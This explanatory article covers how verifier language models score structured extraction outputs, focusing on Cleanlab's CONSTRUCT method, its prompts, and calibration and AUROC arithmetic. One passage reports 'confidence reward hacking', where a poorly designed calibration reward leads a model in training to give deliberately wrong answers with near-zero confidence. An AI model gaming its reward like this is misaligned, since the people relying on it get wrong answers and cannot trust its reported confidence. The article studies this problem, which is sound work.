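# Scoring structured outputs with a verifier language model: whole-output confidence and flagged fields turned into numbers

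## What does it mean for a language model to check a structured output?

A large language model is a program trained to continue text, and by default it answers in prose. Other software can rarely use prose, so developers often ask for a structured output, which is a set of named fields and their values, usually written in JSON, a plain-text data format. A schema specifies which fields must appear and what type of value (text, a number, a list) each may hold. Companies use structured outputs to turn invoices, insurance claims and medical records into database entries.

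The model that fills in the fields is the generator. It sometimes makes errors, and a wrong value looks much like a right one. A common remedy is a second call to a language model, the verifier, which judges the finished output. The verifier may be the same model as the generator or a different one. Its judgement becomes a score, typically between 0 and 1, which helps people decide which outputs to review.

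In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) use a short invoice to introduce CONSTRUCT, a scoring method from Cleanlab, where they both work. The text records a payment of $1,530.00 to Brightstone Manufacturing for an invoice dated February 12, 2024. The task is to extract the vendor, date, total and currency.

| Field | In the text | In the output | Correct? | CONSTRUCT's score |
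|---|---|---|---|---|
| vendor | Brightstone Manufacturing | Brightstone Manufacturing | yes | 0.99 |
| invoice_date | February 12, 2024 | 2024-02-31 | no | 0.03 |
| total_amount | 1,530.00 | 1530.50 | no | 0.16 |
| currency | USD | USD | yes | 0.98 |

The output as a whole gets 0.18.

### Valid form, wrong values

Both wrong values can pass a schema. Providers enforce schemas by constrained decoding, which OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes. A model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, and picks each one from a list of candidates with probabilities. The provider converts the schema into a grammar and, before each token, sets to zero the probability of every candidate that would make the output invalid. The finished output then has the right fields and the right types. But nothing in the grammar refers to the invoice, so it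 allows "1530.50" as well as "1530.00". The announcement warned that mistakes within the values remain possible, and OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, repeats the warning.

The date is a slightly different case because February 31 does not exist. A schema that declares the field as text will still accept it, and one that also declares the text to be a date may accept it too, because JSON Schema (2019), the standard language for schemas, turned format checks off by default. A developer can switch them on or write a calendar check in a few lines. Either would catch February 31 but not a wrong date that exists, such as February 21, and no check of form would catch the extra fifty cents.

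The gap between valid and correct output depends on the material. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on text, scanned pages and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, the overall leader, satisfied the schema in 99.3% of cases but got only 79.8% of individual values right and 46.9% of outputs entirely right. Some of that gap comes from strict marking, which counted "United States" as an error where the answer key had "American". In a side experiment on 115 meeting transcripts, three models were given the schema first only in the prompt, and then with the provider enforcing it as well. Enforcement did little to make the values more accurate, changing the share of correct ones by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

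### Correct fields and correct documents

A field is correct if its value matches the right answer. An empty field is correct if the source text contains nothing that belongs there. A document, meaning the whole output for one source text, is correct only if every field is correct. The invoice output has two correct fields out of four, so the document is wrong. It would also be wrong if it had fifty fields and only one was incorrect.

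Goh and Mueller measured both kinds of accuracy for five generators on four datasets. They cleaned up two existing datasets and wrote two new ones because they had found so many mistakes in the answer keys of public benchmarks. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of fields the generator got right and the second is the percentage of documents.

| Generator | Financial news | Personal data | Insurance claims | Data tables |
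|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.9 / 70.0 | 97.9 / 46.0 | 76.7 / 30.0 | 95.6 / 76.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.2 / 58.0 | 96.6 / 26.0 | 75.0 / 33.3 | 86.3 / 45.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 / 62.4 | 97.9 / 44.0 | 77.5 / 30.0 | 96.4 / 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 / 42.2 | 97.2 / 30.0 | 77.5 / 40.0 | 94.4 / 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.9 / 55.7 | 97.3 / 33.0 | 75.8 / 30.0 | 82.9 / 28.0 |

The personal-data set has 56 fields, from age to postcode. GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46.0% of the documents entirely right. The number of fields is enough to explain a steep drop. If each field had an independent 2.1% chance of being wrong, all 56 would be right in about 30% of documents (0.979⁵⁶).

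If errors were independent, about 30% of documents would have none. The observed share is 46%, so the errors cluster in some documents. Differences in difficulty between fields cannot explain this, because unequal probabilities have a smaller product than equal ones with the same average, which would push the figure below 30%. The average document has 56 × 0.021, or roughly 1.2, wrong fields. Since 46% of documents have none, the other 54% have about 2.2 each. The other four generators show the same pattern on this dataset. For example, 26% of GPT-4.1-mini's documents had no errors, compared with the 14% expected under independence.

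Errors can cluster in a document because one awkward sentence may spoil two fields. In the financial set, one sentence says that a firm named Crestview might sell "its stake in us". GPT-4.1-mini left the company field empty and entered "us" as a location. But errors don't always cluster. If field errors were independent, GPT-5 would get all seven fields right in 0.949⁷, or 69%, of the financial documents, and the observed figure is 70.0%. For the four fields of the insurance set, the same calculation gives 35%, against an observed 30.0%. That gap is probably due to chance, because the document accuracies for the insurance set are all multiples of one thirtieth, so it may hold as few as 30 claims.

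A generator can also get high field accuracy without extracting anything. In the sample document that Goh and Mueller print from the personal-data set, only 4 of the 56 fields contain anything, so a generator that left every field empty would score 52 out of 56, or 93%.

### What the verifier works from

The verifier receives the original request, which includes the source document, along with the schema and the generator's output. For the invoice, this is enough for it to compare 1530.50 with the 1,530.00 in the text and to notice that the date is impossible. It does not receive the right answer. Researchers withhold the answer key and use it afterwards to grade the verifier, and in ordinary use there is no key. The verifier's judgement is therefore another model output, which can also be wrong. The verifier does not have to be a stronger model than the generator. In Goh and Mueller's experiments,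 GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, checked the outputs of all five generators, including GPT-5.

The quality of the source document also limits what a verifier can catch. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) studied scanned invoices and traced many extraction errors to blurred print, ambiguous layouts, or noise from the software that converts the image to text. If that software misreads a digit and the verifier sees only the converted text, a faithful copy of the wrong digit will look correct.

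A developer can question the verifier in two main ways. One is to ask for a document-level confidence, a single number for how likely it is that every field is correct. The other is a flag-first prompt, where the verifier lists the fields that seem wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify before it gives that number. Fixed rules then convert the list into field-level scores, low for the flagged fields and high for the others. For the invoice, a good verifier would respond to the first prompt with a low number, and to the second by flagging the date and the amount and then giving a low number. CONSTRUCT combines both methods and adds calls in which the verifier rates every field.

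In all of these, the verifier writes out its judgement. A confidence that a model writes as a number or a word is called verbalized confidence. The main alternative is to use the probabilities that the generator assigned to the tokens it wrote. *Native Association*, a 2026 paper on reading images of people, scores a field by taking the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long values do not score low merely for being long. Suppose a generator wrote 1530.50 as three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their product is 0.432, and its cube root gives the field a score of about 0.76. Constrained decoding removes invalid candidate tokens, which inflates the probabilities of those that remain, so *Native Association* recomputes the probabilities without the constraint.

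Token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text was for the model, not how likely the text is to be true. In Kumar's example, a model transcribes scanner noise and gives every token a high probability. Token probabilities may also be unavailable. Goh and Mueller could not obtain them from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and J_Kvt reported the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash in a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*.

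### Measuring how good a score is

Researchers can test any score, whatever its source, once they have an answer key. They can use the same measures for fields and whole documents.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The invoice has two correct and two wrong fields, which make four correct-wrong pairs. The correct field scores higher in all four, so AUROC is 1. If the wrong amount had scored 0.985 instead of 0.16, it would have scored higher than the currency, at 0.98. Three of the four pairs would still be in order, for an AUROC of 0.75.

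A reviewer with limited time may care more about the lowest-scored items. Precision among the K lowest-scored items is the share of those K that are wrong. Goh and Mueller set K to the true number of errors, which is two for the invoice. The date and the amount have the two lowest scores and are both wrong, so precision is 1. If the amount had scored 0.985, the two lowest would be the date and the currency, and precision would fall to 0.5. Whether a given precision is good depends on how common errors are. Picking fields at random would also give 0.5 on this invoice, but only about 0.02 among GPT-5's personal-data fields.

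Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard definition: among the predictions made with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* should be correct. If ten fields score 0.9, nine of them should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the items into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of items:

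ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin ÷ all items) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose ten fields score 0.9 and seven are right, while ten others score 0.6 and eight are right. With one bin for each score, both gaps between score and accuracy are 0.2, so ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2. If all twenty fields share one bin, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE depends on the bins in this way, and note that papers rarely justify their choice of bins.

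A score can rank well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point to the simplest case, a constant score equal to the overall accuracy. For example, 97.9% of GPT-5's personal-data fields are correct. If every field gets a score of 0.979, ECE is zero, but AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie, and a reviewer can't tell which field to check first. Milder versions occur in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals whose ECEs lay between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. Yet resolution, which measures how far accuracy differs between high and low scores, was more than twice as high for agreement among repeated answers as for verbalized confidence.

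Dividing the four invoice scores by ten gives the reverse case. The order is the same, so AUROC is still 1, but the two correct fields now score just under 0.1. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that no order-preserving rescaling can change AUROC.

In Kumar's invoice study, the score that ranked fields better was less well calibrated. On 267 test fields, extracting each value five times and measuring how often the answers agreed gave an AUROC of 0.744 and an ECE of 0.075. A trained classifier that also used scan quality and a second reading of the page had a much better AUROC, 0.928, but a worse ECE, 0.199. Kumar then used separate labelled examples to replace each of the classifier's scores with the accuracy observed at similar scores, keeping the order nearly intact. ECE fell to 0.034 and AUROC barely changed, at 0.926. The test set is small and the study used only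 one generator, GPT-4o. Regardless of the sample, though, an order-preserving correction fitted on labelled examples can fix the numbers on a score that ranks well but can't improve a poor ranking.

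## How is a verifier asked for one confidence in the whole output?

A developer shows the verifier the request and the finished output, then asks for one confidence that the whole output is correct. Researchers developed the usual ways of asking this in 2022 and 2023, using trivia, science questions and chat answers, and developers still use much of their wording.

### Where the question comes from

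Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then showed it the question with its own answer, labelled "Proposed Answer", and two options, True and False. They used the model's probability for "True" as its confidence and called it P(True). Answers to which their largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5, but adding twenty improved the calibration. Showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for computer programs and written-out maths solutions than for short answers.

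Later researchers kept the question almost word for word, with mixed results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and compares this total, P(True), with a score based on the average likelihood of the answer's own tokens. On one set of science questions, P(True) had lower calibration error than the likelihood score for the small model Phi-2 (0.064 against 0.134) but higher error for Qwen-1.5B (0.272 against 0.119). In the dialogues of *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) ranked correct answers well, but it barely changed when the user asked again or agreed, and fell mainly when someone contradicted the answer.

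Many providers hid token probabilities, and training on human feedback could distort them. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, therefore had chat models write the probability as part of their answer. With the basic prompt, the model gives its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5's written probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.068, compared with 0.164 for the True/False question. Both methods were poorly calibrated on questions built around popular misconceptions, with errors of 0.389 and 0.470 respectively.

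A written confidence may not be an estimate of correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later the models saw their answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, written confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, while rescaled token probabilities reached 0.62 to 0.80. Written confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness. For numeric ratings, the AUROC for the choice was higher by a median of 0.20, compared with about 0.02 for token probabilities. (The numeric median leaves out one model on one dataset because it gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time.) These models were rating their own answers, so the result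 may not apply to a model that rates another model's output and has no earlier answer of its own.

Rating an output from 1 to 10 comes from chatbot evaluation. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wanted a cheap substitute for human raters. They had GPT-4 grade answers singly and converted the grades into preferences between pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time on first-turn questions, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Later judges are more specialised. One tested in *JudgeBench* (2024) writes its own reference answer before comparing two responses, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists others that researchers trained to judge or gave explicit rubrics.

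### Who gives the number, and when

Adding a confidence entry to the schema takes the least compute, because the generator rates its output in the same call. The entry should come last, because a model writes from left to right and would otherwise rate values it has not yet written. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, had five models return an answer and a confidence together as JSON. On questions about Wikipedia tables, GPT-4o's confidence averaged 99.5%, but its accuracy was 76.2%. Its AUROC was 0.522, so its confidence was nearly useless for finding errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an AUROC of 0.812 with the same method.

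A developer who can train the generator may be able to improve its confidence entry, but a poorly chosen reward can encourage deliberately wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that depend on both the answer and the stated confidence *c*. One family gives 1 − *k*(1 − *c*)² for a correct answer and −*kc*² for a wrong one. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, stating *c* = *p* gives the highest average reward, *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*). With *k* = 2 and *p* = 0.3, that is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero, for a reward of about 0. With *k* = 1, the average reward for stating *c* = *p* is *p*², which is never negative, so the incentive disappears. Tan and colleagues call the problem confidence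 reward hacking and found it in training on practical datasets.

The second arrangement is to question the same model again after it has answered. Some researchers continue the conversation, so the model still sees its earlier work. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) puts the model's full reasoning into the new turn. Others open a fresh call and paste in only the question and the answer. Kadavath and colleagues note that language models usually have no explicit way to tell their own text from someone else's, so in a fresh call the prompt has to identify who wrote the answer. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) calls it "your previous answer", while CONSTRUCT's prompt attributes it to an untrustworthy assistant.

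Asking again does not reliably give a better number. Tian and colleagues compared a confidence given with the answer to one given in a second turn. For GPT-3.5 on trivia, the second turn nearly doubled ECE, from 0.068 to 0.131. When the model gave two guesses instead of one, the difference almost vanished (0.050 and 0.047). Voss also tried both arrangements, on a harder set of table questions, and measured AUROC:

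| Model | Confidence entry beside the answer | "Is your answer correct?" in a later turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.697 | 0.624 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.756 | 0.423 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.747 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.675 | 0.623 |
| GPT-4o | 0.723 | 0.768 |

The confidence entry did better for four of the five models, and Gemini's later judgement was worse than guessing. But the wording and the timing both changed, so the table can't show which one caused the difference.

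Finally, a different model can do the rating. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, point out that any two-step method allows this, although they used one model for both steps. Goh and Mueller used a different model in most of their tests, where GPT-4.1-mini rated its own outputs and those of four other models. The choice between these last two arrangements depends partly on whether a model is a worse judge of its own work than of another model's.

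### CONSTRUCT's document-level prompt

The prompt first describes what the verifier will see: a user request and the proposed answer of an "untrustworthy AI assistant". This may counter models' bias toward rating their own answers as plausible, which Kadavath and colleagues describe. Goh and Mueller did not report a trial without this wording.

The request, the schema and the output come next. Tags mark the start and end of each part, because Goh and Mueller find that models follow instructions better in that format.

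The verifier must then argue, in no more than 300 words, why the answer might be wrong. For the invoice, a good argument would mention the impossible date and the extra fifty cents. After writing the argument, the verifier reconsiders the answer and gives its score. Each token depends on the ones before it, so putting the score last lets the argument affect it. If the verifier had to score first, it would write its argument to fit the score.

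The argument is deliberately one-sided, an approach with some precedent. Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives to their own view. Tian and colleagues applied this idea to models by having them list several guesses with a probability for each. On science questions, GPT-3.5's ECE fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning brought no such gain. But listing rival answers is different from attacking a given one, and a verifier that must find fault may end up with too little confidence in a correct answer. The instruction to look at the answer again is the only safeguard against this.

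The score runs from 0 to 100, with 0 for an obviously incorrect answer, and CONSTRUCT rescales it to between 0 and 1, so 35 becomes 0.35. When Goh and Mueller removed this call from CONSTRUCT's five, overall AUROC fell by 4.4% in relative terms, which would lower an AUROC of 0.900 to about 0.860. The call therefore adds something that the other four do not. Because the test removed the whole call, it can't show whether the benefit came from the argument, the word "untrustworthy" or simply having a fifth call.

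The prompt doesn't specify whether one wrong field makes the whole answer incorrect. Goh and Mueller describe the verifier as judging whether the entire output is correct, with all fields considered jointly, but the printed prompt only requests the verifier's certainty that "the proposed Answer is correct" and never mentions fields. Hsu and colleagues, quoting earlier work, explain that a single score for a long output is ambiguous because 75% can mean either a 75% chance that everything is right or certainty that three quarters of it is right. Suppose exactly one of the 56 personal-data fields is clearly wrong and the rest are clearly right. The score should be 0 on the first reading and 98 on the second. The rule about obviously incorrect answers favours 0, but only if the verifier treats one bad field as making the whole answer obviously incorrect. A developer could resolve the ambiguity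 by stating in the prompt that a single wrong field makes the answer wrong.

### Why the generic judge prompt measures something else

As a baseline, Goh and Mueller used Zheng and colleagues' single-answer prompt almost unchanged, adding the schema to the question. They ask the verifier to judge the response's quality impartially, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The verifier writes a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10.

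Accuracy is one of six factors here, and another, creativity, should play no role in filling in a field such as a currency code. An extraction can be wrong and still do well on most of the other factors. The invoice output is relevant and contains every requested field, but one field is off by fifty cents. A judge of quality could reasonably give it an 8.

A judge that rewards detail may even score an invented value above a correct empty one. One of Goh and Mueller's insurance claims describes a customer who slipped in a shop and mentions no insured object. The correct value was therefore empty, but GPT-4.1-mini invented an object with the identifier OBJ-000001 and the type "Other".

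The evidence for the generic prompt also comes from a different task. Zheng and colleagues validated it against human preferences between chatbot answers and acknowledge that it merges accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number. Its high agreement with human raters is therefore weak support for using it to find wrong fields. The prompt is also a weak baseline. When CONSTRUCT beats it, part of the gap may come from scoring correctness instead of quality, and part from making five calls instead of one.

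Even a judge that attends to accuracy can be misled by the answers it is shown. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a maths problem about buying books, whose correct total is $280. GPT-4 solved it when asked separately. But when it compared two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it wrote out the right subtotals, mistakenly added them up to $295 and judged that answer correct. In 20 such comparisons on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the standard prompt. This fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was shown a solution it had produced independently.

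For an invoice, the equivalent would be to extract the fields again without seeing the first output, then compare the two results. CONSTRUCT prompts its verifier to criticize the answer but not to extract the fields again, so the verifier always sees the proposed values as it works.

### Errors the verifier overlooks

A verifier that gives one score for the whole output may not examine every field. Goh and Mueller found that it systematically overlooked mistakes in certain fields, while a verifier that had to rate every field in a single call caught them. Goh and Mueller do not report how many errors the first verifier missed or which kinds of field it neglected.

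Missed errors do less damage to a document-level score when the document has several errors, because noticing one is enough to justify a low score. If a verifier misses each wrong field 30% of the time, independently, it will miss both of two errors only 9% of the time. GPT-5's faulty personal-data outputs had about 2.2 wrong fields on average, which gives the verifier more chances to notice one. If the verifier systematically neglects certain fields, though, both errors may fall in them, so a second error helps less than this calculation suggests.

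Goh and Mueller attribute the oversights to limited processing capacity. A language model uses a mechanism called self-attention to draw on earlier text as it writes each token. They argue that to check one field, the model must attend to the extracted value, the matching part of the schema, the relevant instructions and the right passage of the document. With many fields, it has to divide its capacity among them, and an off-the-shelf model has never learned which fields need the most. Requiring the model to write something about every field would force it to attend to each one.

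This is a hypothesis, and they did not test the mechanism. It fits their result that separate calls for each field found errors better than a single call that rated all the fields. Other explanations also fit. The verifier may stop looking after it finds one good argument against the answer. The 300-word limit leaves about five words per field in an output with 56 fields, although correct fields need no words. The verifier may lack knowledge of what a field requires, in which case more attention would not help. Or it may detect the error but rate it too small to lower the score.

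An experimenter could separate these explanations by planting a single known error in otherwise correct outputs. Under the capacity hypothesis, the verifier should miss the error more often as the number of other fields grows, even if the document and the total prompt length stay the same. If raising the word limit removes the misses, the limit was too low. If the verifier still misses the error when asked about that field alone, it probably cannot interpret the field correctly. If its written argument mentions the error but the score stays high, the verifier detected the error and the scoring instructions are at fault.

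## How are flagged fields turned into numeric scores?

A reviewer can't tell from a single score for a whole output which fields to check. CONSTRUCT identifies those fields with four of its five calls. Two of those four use flag-first prompts, and in the other two the verifier rates every field.

### The two flag-first prompts

Both prompts give the verifier the same material as the document-level prompt, but the verifier has to look for something different with each one.

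Under Goh and Mueller's "accuracy assessment" prompt, the verifier must be extremely strict and list any top-level field that is likely to be incorrect, incomplete, unverifiable or misleading. A partly correct value counts as potentially incorrect, and an empty field is wrong if it should contain something. Unsupported assumptions and superfluous content count against a field, and even a small inaccuracy is enough to flag it. A verifier that follows these rules has to flag the total on the invoice from the first section, even though it is only fifty cents off.

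The confidence assessment has no such rules and begins with the question of how the user can be sure that each field is correct. For every top-level field, the verifier should describe the evidence for the value, judge how reliable that evidence is, and note any weaknesses. This might catch different errors. A verifier looking for mistakes could miss an invented identifier such as OBJ-000001 because it looks normal, but a verifier that has to cite evidence will find none in the document. This is only a guess, because Goh and Mueller did not report which errors each prompt caught.

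In both cases the verifier answers with a JSON object that has three entries. A good answer to the accuracy assessment of the invoice might look like this (the content is made up):

```json
{
  "explanation": "Vendor and currency match the text. The date and the total do not.",
  "incorrect_fields": [
    {"field_name": "invoice_date",
     "explanation": "February 31 does not exist. The text has February 12."},
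    {"field_name": "total_amount",
     "explanation": "The text has 1,530.00."}
  ],
  "confidence_score": 3
}
```

If nothing seems wrong, the list stays empty. The last entry is a confidence score for the whole document. It ranges from 0 to 100 in the accuracy assessment and from 0 to 10 in the confidence assessment, where it is called "rating". Both prompts require a very low number if the verifier has flagged anything.

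In this order, the explanation can influence the flags, and the flags can influence the number. Within each flag, however, the verifier outputs the field's name before the reason. If the reason ends up describing the value as acceptable, the name is already in the list and the software will still count it. Putting the reason first would avoid this.

Another problem is that the confidence assessment requires a detailed, field-by-field evaluation, but the verifier can only write it in the JSON object's explanation, which is supposed to be brief. A reasoning model can work through the fields before it starts its answer, but GPT-4.1-mini, the verifier in Goh and Mueller's experiments, is not a reasoning model. On an output with 56 fields, it would have to leave out either detail or some of the fields.

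### From a list to 0.1 and 0.9

The conversion rule has two cases:

score of a field = α if the verifier listed it, β if it did not, with 0 ≤ α ≪ β ≤ 1

CONSTRUCT sets α to 0.1 and β to 0.9. In the answer above, the date and total fields each get 0.1, and the vendor and currency fields each get 0.9. The scores depend only on which fields the verifier named. The software may show the verifier's reasons to a reviewer, but they don't affect the scores.

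Goh and Mueller give two reasons for collecting flags. First, the document-level confidence depends on whether any field is wrong, so the prompt makes the verifier write this down before it gives the number. They report that this often improves the number. Second, the same list sorts the fields into two classes, which provides field-level scores without extra output from the verifier. They also found that a verifier's answers get worse when one call asks for too much, and listing flags takes less output than rating every field. If one field in 56 is wrong, the verifier writes one name and one reason, while a call that rates every field needs 56 reasons and 56 ratings.

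They don't explain the choice of 0.1 and 0.9, and for a single flag-first call the choice has no effect on ranking. Any α below β puts the flagged fields under the unflagged ones, and AUROC depends only on how often the flags are right:

AUROC = ½ × (1 + share of wrong fields flagged − share of correct fields flagged)

Suppose a verifier flags 70% of the wrong fields and 5% of the correct ones, and we compare a random correct field with a random wrong one. The correct field scores higher if the verifier flagged only the wrong one, which happens in 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of cases. The two tie if the verifier flagged both (3.5%) or neither (28.5%), and ties count half. The total is 0.665 + 0.16 = 0.825, which matches the formula. It would still be 0.825 with α = 0.4 and β = 0.6.

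The values do matter once the software averages flags with other scores. What counts then is the gap between them. With a gap of 0.8, one flag lowers an average of four answers by 0.2. With α = 0 and β = 1, it would lower the average by 0.25, so the flags would carry more weight against the ratings. Shifting both values together changes nothing in the ranking: with 0 and 0.8, every field would score 0.05 less and the order would stay the same. (Which values would make the scores calibrated is a separate question, and answering it takes labelled data.)

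The verifier's own token probabilities could replace the fixed values, so that a less certain flag would count for less. Goh and Mueller found these probabilities "too overconfident and noisy to be effective", though they give no figures. The answer format may be one cause. The verifier writes in its explanation that the date is wrong before it lists the date, so the field's name then gets a probability near 1 whether or not the explanation was right. There is also no obvious probability to use for an unflagged field, because the verifier writes nothing when it leaves a field out.

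### Rating every field

The other two calls score each field directly. In one, the verifier writes an argument for why the value might be incorrect and then a number from 0 to 100, which the software divides by 100. This prompt is also strict, so partly correct values must not get high scores, an obviously incorrect value gets 0, and a value that the verifier cannot check must not score above 50.

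In the other call, the verifier picks one of five phrases, as in a survey with a Likert scale. CONSTRUCT converts them as follows:

| Phrase | Score |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 |
| Mostly Certain | 0.75 |
| Somewhat Certain | 0.5 |
| Uncertain | 0.25 |
| Likely Incorrect | 0 |

The scores are evenly spaced, but the phrases may not represent evenly spaced probabilities. "Uncertain" could easily mean a fifty-fifty chance, yet it scores 0.25, and a value rated likely to be incorrect gets 0, the same as one rated certainly incorrect. Unlike the numeric prompt, this one lets the verifier give reasons for rating a value as certainly correct, so it doesn't have to produce an argument against every field.

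The ratings restore some of the detail that flags lose. The verifier can flag a value because it contradicts the document or because the verifier can't confirm it, and each flag is worth 0.1 in both cases. In the numeric rating, a contradicted value should get 0, while an unconfirmed one could get up to 50.

### Averaging the four answers

A field's final score is the plain average of the two ratings and the two flag values. Here is how that might work out for the invoice, with invented answers:

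| Field | Rating out of 100 | Phrase | Accuracy assessment | Confidence assessment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vendor | 100 | Certain | not flagged | not flagged | 0.95 |
| invoice_date | 0 | Likely Incorrect | flagged | flagged | 0.05 |
| total_amount | 20 | Uncertain | flagged | not flagged | 0.3625 |
| currency | 95 | Mostly Certain | not flagged | not flagged | 0.875 |

The total field's score is (0.20 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.3625. The vendor and date fields are at the two ends of the possible range, which runs from (0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.05 to (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.95.

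The number of flags narrows the range further:

| Flags | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| one | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| two | 0.05 | 0.55 |

These ranges overlap, so high ratings can outweigh flags. A field with two flags and top ratings scores 0.55, which is more than an unflagged field that got 0 in both ratings. If reviewers check only fields below 0.5, they see a field with one flag only if its two ratings add up to less than 1. If they check only fields below 0.4, they never see a field that neither flag-first call flagged, however low its ratings.

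The sample errors that Goh and Mueller print in an appendix fit this arithmetic. All the outputs came from GPT-4.1-mini, which was also the verifier. The ten correct fields shown all score exactly 0.95, which is only possible with top marks from all four calls. The seven wrong fields are more varied:

| Field and value | What is wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Company: empty | the text names Crestview | 0.05 |
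| Location: "us" | it is a pronoun | 0.1875 |
| SEX: "sex" | the word comes from "sex education seminar" | 0.05 |
| ORDINALDIRECTION: "NE Northeast" | should be "Northeast" | 0.75 |
| insured_objects: an object of type "Other" | the claim mentions no object | 0.25 |
| column_max: a text value | text columns have no maximum | 0.05 |
| column_min: a text value | text columns have no minimum | 0.05 |

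Some of these scores show how the verifier answered. A score of 0.1875 means the four answers add up to 0.75. Both flag-first calls must have flagged "us", because even one flagged and one unflagged value would add up to 1 (0.1 + 0.9). The two flagged values add up to 0.2, so the two ratings must add up to 0.55. For instance, the verifier could have rated "us" 30 out of 100 and "Uncertain".

Other scores are ambiguous. The direction field's 0.75 could come from one flag and two perfect ratings, or from no flags and ratings that add up to 1.2, such as 0.45 and 0.75. Either way, most of the four answers were too favourable, and the wrong value scored well above the midpoint of the scale, though still below every correct field in the sample. Goh and Mueller selected these examples to illustrate the method, so the clean separation is not evidence of how well the scores work in general.

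The range also holds only if all four answers arrive. CONSTRUCT makes its calls in parallel and ignores any that take too long. If a flag-first call drops out, a field with otherwise perfect answers scores (1 + 1 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.967. If a rating drops out instead, the field scores 0.933. The change is larger when the only call that would have flagged a field times out. The field's score then rises from 0.75 to 0.967, which is higher than the score of a field that passed all four checks.

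CONSTRUCT also uses the four answers to choose an explanation for the reviewer, taking the text from whichever call gave the field its lowest score. A rating of 0 is lower than the score for a flag (α = 0.1), so when a field gets both, the reviewer sees the reason from the rating. For a field that scores 0.95, the lowest values are the two 0.9s, which come with no reason specific to the field. The appendix still prints a reason for each correct field, so the software presumably falls back on one of the ratings.

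### Published scores outside the range

Several of Cleanlab's published scores lie outside the range 0.05 to 0.95, including 0.99, 0.98 and 0.03 in the invoice example. The invoice scores also appear in a blog post of December 12, 2025, *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (Goh and Mueller, 2025), where they came from a separate program that connects to Cleanlab's service. The public code repository, Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025), dates from five days later, so the scores may reflect an earlier or different configuration.

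A late call can't explain scores above 0.967, because a field's score cannot exceed that if even one flag value enters its average. Leaving out both flag-first calls would explain them, since ratings of 98 and "Certain" average 0.99.

Cleanlab's *Scoring Structured Output Responses with TLM*, the tutorial for the open-source package, offers a better clue. In its example, a model extracts personal data from a letter about Fleta London Emard. The model gets the last name right, but puts "Fleta London" in the first-name field and enters "Investment Account" as the account number. With default settings, the last name scores 0.999, the first name 0.13961111… and the account number 0.001.

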